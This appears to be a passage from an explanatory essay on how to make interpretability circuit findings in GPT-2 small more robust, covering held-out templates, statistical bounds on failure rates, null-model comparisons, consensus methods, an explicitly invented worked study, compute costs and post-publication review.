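The plan should set numbers that make success by luck unlikely. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. If the researcher had picked ten at random, on average one would be among the top 14, and five or more would be among them less than once in 1,000 attempts. But some heads matter for many tasks, so random heads are too easy to beat. A stricter plan would also require the ten heads to do better than ten heads that matter for an unrelated task, such as greater-than.

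The plan should also state what each kind of failure would mean. If the ten heads pass in ABBA order but fail in BABA order, the researcher could commit to claiming a circuit only for ABBA prompts. If they pass in both orders but faithfulness is too low, the heads may be right but the circuit incomplete. Deciding this in advance prevents the researcher from later redefining the task as whatever the circuit does.

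## Which safeguards suit circuit studies?

A registered plan fixes a researcher's choices in advance, but it doesn't show whether a circuit works on sentences the researcher never tried. The table lists nine steps that would help show this, in the order a researcher would take them.

| Step | Has anyone tested it? |
|---|---|
| 1. Declare the population of prompts that the claim is about | No, this is a suggestion |
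| 2. Log every template, with its score and the reason for keeping or dropping it | No, though Vaccaro's preregistration template asks for similar information |
| 3. Set whole templates aside for the final test | Only outside circuit research |
| 4. Look for groups of prompts with different circuits before averaging | Yes, by Rai and colleagues, with mixed results |
| 5. Report how much the circuit changes under resampling | Yes, by Méloux and colleagues |
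| 6. Publish a table of transfer between templates | For task variants, by Rai and colleagues |
| 7. Compare the circuit with random circuits and untrained models | Random circuits yes, untrained models mostly with other methods |
| 8. Run a small multiverse analysis | A large one, in *Explanation Multiplicity* |
| 9. Word the claim to match the prompts tested | No, this is a suggestion |

A "yes" means that researchers have applied the safeguard to circuits and reported the results. Nobody has yet shown that circuits found using these safeguards hold up better in later studies.

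### What can held-out templates prove?

Circuit researchers usually test a circuit on new prompts from the templates they used to find it. Only the names and objects change, so the test can't show whether the circuit depends on the rest of the wording.

*Cycle-Consistent Neural Explanation of Formal Verification Certificates* (2026) gives an idea of how much such a test can miss. It describes a neural network that explains the output of software for proving programs correct. The data had four templates in each of 12 categories. The researchers trained the network on three templates per category and tested it on the fourth, rotating until every template had been tested. The explanations scored 90.0% for soundness on familiar templates and 82.4% on unseen ones. The drop was 3 points in some categories and 11 in others.

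For circuits, the number of held-out templates determines how strong a claim the test can support. Suppose a circuit fails on a share f of all the templates in the population. The chance that it passes on n templates drawn at random is (1 − f)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of f that makes this chance 5%:

f = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Held-out templates, all passed | Failure rate could still be as high as |
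|---|---|
| 1 | 95% |
| 4 | 53% |
| 8 | 31% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | 5% |

Four passes are strong evidence against a failure rate of 80%, because a circuit that fails on 80% of templates would pass all four only 0.2% of the time. But they can't rule out a failure rate of 50%, since a circuit that fails on half of templates would still pass all four about 6% of the time. If the circuit passes on three templates and fails on one, the upper bound on its failure rate rises to 75%. Using more names per template doesn't lower the bound, because n is the number of templates, not the number of prompts.

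The bound holds only if the researcher draws the templates at random from the declared population, so writing four more variations on a favourite sentence doesn't qualify. Researchers can make a random draw possible by building templates from interchangeable parts. For example, six openings, ten settings and eight ways of handing something over give 480 templates, from which a computer can pick at random. The bound then applies to those 480 templates, not to English in general.

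A researcher can also use each held-out template only once, because repairing a circuit after it fails and retesting it on the same templates turns them into discovery templates.

### Comparing a circuit with nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in its brain that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The analysis tested a huge number of spots without correcting for how many it tested, so some passed by chance.

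*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), a position paper, argues that interpretability researchers should also apply their whole method to a null model, which resembles the real one but lacks the mechanism they are looking for. If the method still returns a convincing explanation, its explanation of the real model is weak evidence. Researchers can make a null model by randomising all the weights, randomising a single layer, shuffling the correct answers, or stopping training early.

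To turn this into a significance test, a researcher analyses B null models and counts the number k that score at least as high as the real one. Then

p = (1 + k) / (B + 1)

If the real model were no different from the B null models, it would be equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it would come first with probability 1/(B + 1). Twenty null models are therefore enough to reach p = 1/21, or about 0.048.

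The paper applies this to probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT, an older language model, could tell positive film reviews from negative ones better than chance, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 randomised copies of BERT. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomised copies. Much of the information is already in the words, and random layers preserve it.

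Circuits need a slightly different test, because a faithfulness score can be high even when there is nothing to explain. Suppose an untrained model has an average logit difference of 0.012 on IOI prompts and its empty circuit has 0.002. A circuit that reaches 0.010 recovers 0.008 of the 0.010 gap, so its faithfulness is 0.8, although the model can't do the task. Comparing the recovered logit difference between the trained and untrained models avoids this problem. In the trained model it might be 2.4, or 300 times the 0.008 recovered in the untrained one.

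That comparison is easy to pass, however, and passing it shows only that the trained model has a behaviour to explain. Many different circuits could reproduce that behaviour. Random circuits of the same size in the trained model are a more relevant comparison, though also an easy one. In *Explanation Multiplicity*, two discovered circuits overlapped by 0.14 on average, about 45 times the overlap expected from random circuits of the median size, and Mahale still calls this weak evidence. A circuit of the same size for an unrelated task is a stricter comparison.

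A null model cannot show which of several working circuits is the right one. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates this with a system in which A and B both copy an input of 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either of them is 1. A circuit containing only A or only B reproduces the full system's output. A researcher can distinguish the B-only circuit from the full system by setting A to 1 while the input is 0, because the full system then outputs 1 and the B-only circuit outputs 0. The paper recommends reporting all the circuits that fit when no such experiment separates them.

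### Does consensus hide differences between templates?

Another approach is to find many circuits and keep only what they agree on. *CIRCUS* does this for attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt. It works as follows:

1. Make one attribution graph and prune it several times, with different thresholds for keeping nodes and edges.
2. Give each edge a stability score, the share of the pruned graphs that contain it.
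3. Call edges with a score of 1 the core, those from 0.5 up to 1 contingent, and the rest noise.
4. Report the core as the circuit.

The method prunes some graphs with strict node thresholds and loose edge thresholds, and others with loose node thresholds and strict edge thresholds, so that each graph loses different parts. If every pruned graph contained the next smaller one, the core would just be the smallest graph.

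The paper tests this on 50 short factual prompts in Gemma-2 2B and 20 in Llama-3.2 1B. The core was about one-fortieth the size of all the pruned graphs combined. With nine sets of thresholds, it retained 81% of the total edge weight in Gemma and 89% in Llama. Patching the core's nodes shifted the model's output towards another answer by 19.4 on average, compared with 6.8 for random nodes and 34.2 for all the nodes in the combined graphs. The extra steps added 5.5% to the computing time. But on 13 of the 50 Gemma prompts, the core retained no more edge weight than the same number of edges picked at random from the combined graphs.

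These results concern thresholds, not prompts, because every pruned graph comes from the same prompt. Parekh's blog post about the method, *The Parliament in the Model*, describes a broader version that also varies the examples and the way of scoring edges, but the paper's experiments don't test it. The post also sets the cutoff for strict consensus at 50%, while the paper requires an edge to appear in every graph.

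Taking a consensus across templates could hide differences that a researcher needs to know about. Suppose someone finds a circuit for each of eight sets of IOI prompts, four in ABBA order and four in BABA order. An edge that the model uses in every ABBA set but no BABA set gets a stability score of 0.5, the same as an edge that turns up in half of the sets by chance. A strict consensus discards both. If only three of the eight sets were in ABBA order, the first edge would score 0.375 and count as noise.

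This is a realistic danger in GPT-2 small, where IOI circuits differ by name order. The word-copying study also gives reason for caution, because in Pythia-1.4B the edges shared by the circuits for all five conditions kept only 14% of the full circuits' accuracy.

A simple remedy is to look for groups first and calculate stability scores within each group, though nobody seems to have tested this. The first edge would then score 1 for ABBA and 0 for BABA, while the second would score about 0.5 for both.

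### An invented study from start to finish

Suppose a researcher wants to find the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small and has the 480 templates described above. All the results in this example are invented.

The researcher first tries five other templates and logs them all. The model gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on many prompts from two of these templates, so the researcher excludes sentences of that type from the population and records the reason. A computer then draws 12 templates from the 480 and sets four aside. Each template gets 100 prompts in ABBA order and 100 in BABA order, which makes 1,600 prompts for discovery and 800 for the final test.

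The researcher keeps the prompts that the model gets wrong, whereas Chen and colleagues filtered their IOI dataset to include only prompts the model got right. Either choice is defensible, as long as the researcher words the claim to match the prompts used.

The researcher then scores every edge on every discovery prompt and clusters the prompts by their scores. The prompts form two groups that match the two name orders almost perfectly. Circuits from random splits of the same size differ much less than circuits from these two groups. The researcher therefore finds a separate circuit of 400 edges for each order, ABBA and BABA.

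To measure stability, the researcher resamples whole templates, because resampling individual prompts would mostly show the effect of different names. Each of the 100 resamples draws eight templates with replacement and contains about five different ones on average. The average overlap is 0.74 for the ABBA circuits and 0.83 for the BABA circuits, so only the BABA circuit passes the tentative threshold of 0.8 suggested by Méloux and colleagues.

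The researcher also finds a circuit for each template in each order and tests it on new prompts from all the others. Nearly all of these circuits have a faithfulness between 0.75 and 1.05 on other templates in the same order, but most fall below 0.6 on templates in a different order. This supports the decision to report two circuits.

Only now does the researcher open the held-out set. The registered plan counts a faithfulness between 0.8 and 1.2 as a pass.

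| Held-out template | ABBA circuit on ABBA prompts | BABA circuit on BABA prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.88 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| 11 | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| 12 | 0.58 | 0.86 |

The BABA circuit passes on all four templates, but with so few templates its failure rate could still be as high as 53%. The ABBA circuit fails on one, template 12, so its failure rate could be as high as 75%. The researcher may study template 12 to find out what went wrong, but would need to draw new templates to test a repaired circuit.

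Both circuits recover far more of the logit difference than any of 100 random circuits of the same size (p = 1/101 ≈ 0.01). They also recover more than a 400-edge circuit for the greater-than task. The same search on 20 untrained copies of GPT-2 small recovers almost no logit difference.

Finally, the researcher varies the analysis. Two kinds of corrupted prompt, two metrics, two ablation methods and three circuit sizes give 24 specifications. *Agentic Path Maps* (2026) warns that too many alternatives, or poorly justified ones, can hide meaningful effects, so the researcher includes only options with a stated reason. The BABA circuit passes on all four templates in 20 specifications. The other four all use 200 edges and a corrupted prompt with three new names. Since using that corrupted prompt tests a different question, the researcher reports its results separately instead of averaging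 them with the rest.

It would be tempting to write that the study found the IOI circuit in GPT-2 small. The evidence supports a narrower claim:

- In BABA order, a circuit of 400 edges reproduces 80–120% of the model's preference for the right name on four out of four templates drawn at random from a stated set of 480.
- In ABBA order, a partly different circuit does so on three out of four.
- The study doesn't establish whether either circuit works on most of the 480 templates, or on any others.

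### How much computing would this take?

A forward pass is one run of the model on one prompt, and a backward pass costs about as much as two of these. EAP-IG with five blends needs two forward passes for each prompt, plus a forward and a backward pass for each blend, so the total cost is equivalent to about 17 forward passes. Testing a circuit takes about two per prompt. The invented study would then need roughly this many:

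| Part of the study | Forward passes |
|---|---|
| Four searches on 1,600 prompts (two corrupted prompts, two metrics) | 108,800 |
| Transfer tests with 16 circuits on 16 sets of 100 prompts | 51,200 |
| Held-out tests of 24 specifications | 38,400 |
| 100 random circuits on 800 prompts | 160,000 |
| Searches on 20 untrained models | 544,000 |
| Grouping and resampling | None |
| Total | 902,400 |

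A study with one search and one test would need about 28,800, so the safeguards increase the total about 31-fold. The untrained models account for most of the increase. Using 200 prompts for each of them instead of 1,600 would halve the total.

Grouping and resampling need no further runs because the researcher can store the edge scores for every prompt and average them in different ways. For GPT-2 small, 32,491 scores for each of 1,600 prompts take up about 200 megabytes. *Certified Circuits* uses a similar shortcut, so its 1,000 searches on random parts of a dataset take only about 2.4 times as long as one ordinary search.

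The whole study would take little computing time in absolute terms. With prompts of 20 tokens and hardware that does 10 trillion useful operations per second, which is modest for a current data-centre chip, it would take about 8 minutes for GPT-2 small and 8 hours for a model with 8 billion parameters. Real software would be slower, perhaps by several times, because removing individual edges takes extra work.

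Researchers who use slower search methods would have to test far fewer prompts or specifications. According to *CircuitKIT*, ACDC needs a forward pass for each edge it considers removing, which comes to about 52 million passes for one search on 1,600 prompts. Exact patching takes two passes for every edge and prompt, or about 104 million.

The larger demand is probably on the researcher's time. The researcher has to define the population, check that 480 combinations make sensible sentences and justify every specification, and nobody has measured how long this takes.

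### Reviewing circuits after publication

Other researchers can keep testing a circuit after its discoverers stop. Lan and colleagues propose an online platform for this, where anyone could post replications, failed attempts, criticisms and experiments too small for a paper. They call this continuous reviewing and see it as an addition to peer review. The platform doesn't exist yet, and they acknowledge that it would depend on researchers choosing to take part.

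They argue that much of this knowledge already exists but is hard to find. In a LessWrong comment, for example, a researcher reported retesting the IOI circuit with causal scrubbing, a stricter method, and recovering only a fraction of the original logit difference. A newcomer who reads only the paper would miss this. To encourage contributions, the platform would credit people for reviews and partial results, much as software developers get credit for small changes to shared code.

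The platform would also track which evidence each claim depends on. If someone showed that an experiment was flawed, the platform would warn everyone following a claim based on it. Useful habits could gradually become guidelines, which researchers could challenge and revise at any time. Lan and colleagues cite precedents in other fields, such as the minimum reporting rules that biologists use for gene-activity experiments.

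Their draft checklist for auditing a patching study has ten steps. Auditors would collect the code and prompts, check that the corrupted prompts read naturally and actually change the model's behaviour, reproduce some of the results, and repeat the analysis with other metrics, corrupted prompts and random seeds. In an invented example, a study claims to have found the components that a medical model uses to recognise heart attacks. The auditors find no problems with the prompts or code. But the study measured only the probability of the label "urgent", and when the auditors switch to the logit difference between "urgent" and "not urgent", several of these components have almost no effect or the opposite effect.

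For prompt choice, such a platform could expand the held-out set over time. If 16 people each tested the invented BABA circuit on one more randomly drawn template and it passed every time, the upper bound on its failure rate would fall from 53% to 14%. This would work only if they agreed in advance to post the result whether the circuit passed or failed. People who try a template out of curiosity may be more likely to post a failure than a pass, because failures are more interesting.

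### Would a checklist make matters worse?

A long list of safeguards could discourage researchers from exploring. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its recommendations because that work aims to generate hypotheses. Of the nine steps, only the log has to start on the first day, and software can save each template and its score automatically. Researchers can still try anything on the discovery templates.

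False assurance is a more serious worry. A researcher could follow all nine steps with 480 nearly identical templates and get an excellent result while learning little about the task. Lan and colleagues demonstrate an automated checker with a related weakness. It uses a language model to check whether a written account of a circuit mentions evidence for ten criteria, such as tests on held-out data and comparisons with null models. A sample account of an IOI circuit met eight, but lacked results for several random seeds and didn't examine arbitrary choices between equally good edges. Because the checker uses only the written account, a study with badly done experiments would get the same score as a sound one with the same written account.

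Lan and colleagues respond that passing an audit should count as one piece of evidence, not proof. That is sensible, but a busy regulator may still treat a completed checklist as approval. Publishing the full list of templates is a better safeguard than any score, because a reader can see within minutes whether the sentences are all alike.

The safeguards should also depend on how people will use the result:

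| | Small exploratory study | Claim used in safety or regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Population | Describe it in a sentence or two | Define it precisely enough for an outsider to draw from it |
| Templates | Log them all and hold out at least one | Have an outsider draw at least 59 after the researchers have registered the circuit |
| Results | Give the faithfulness for every template | Add groups, resampling and the full transfer table |
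| Comparisons | 20 random circuits of the same size | Add circuits for other tasks and untrained models |
| Specifications | One, stated in full | A small multiverse, with a reason for every option |
| Claim | Name the templates tested | Give the upper bound on the failure rate and have an outsider rerun the study |

The minimum version adds perhaps an afternoon of work. Its single held-out template can reveal a bad circuit but provides little evidence that a circuit is good, so the claim should cover only sentences similar to those tested.

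For the full version, 59 templates are enough only if the circuit passes on every one and a failure rate of up to 5% is acceptable. Allowing one failure raises the number to 93, and lowering the acceptable rate to 1% with no failures raises it to 299. Regulators would have to choose the acceptable rate. Lan and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires systems to be transparent enough for users to interpret their output, but doesn't clearly define how much transparency is enough, as the accompanying guidance acknowledges.

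The population that prompts are drawn from matters even more when a company relies on a circuit to monitor a deployed model. A random sample from templates that its researchers invented tests the wrong sentences. The company should draw the held-out prompts from the model's actual use and take a new sample whenever that use changes.
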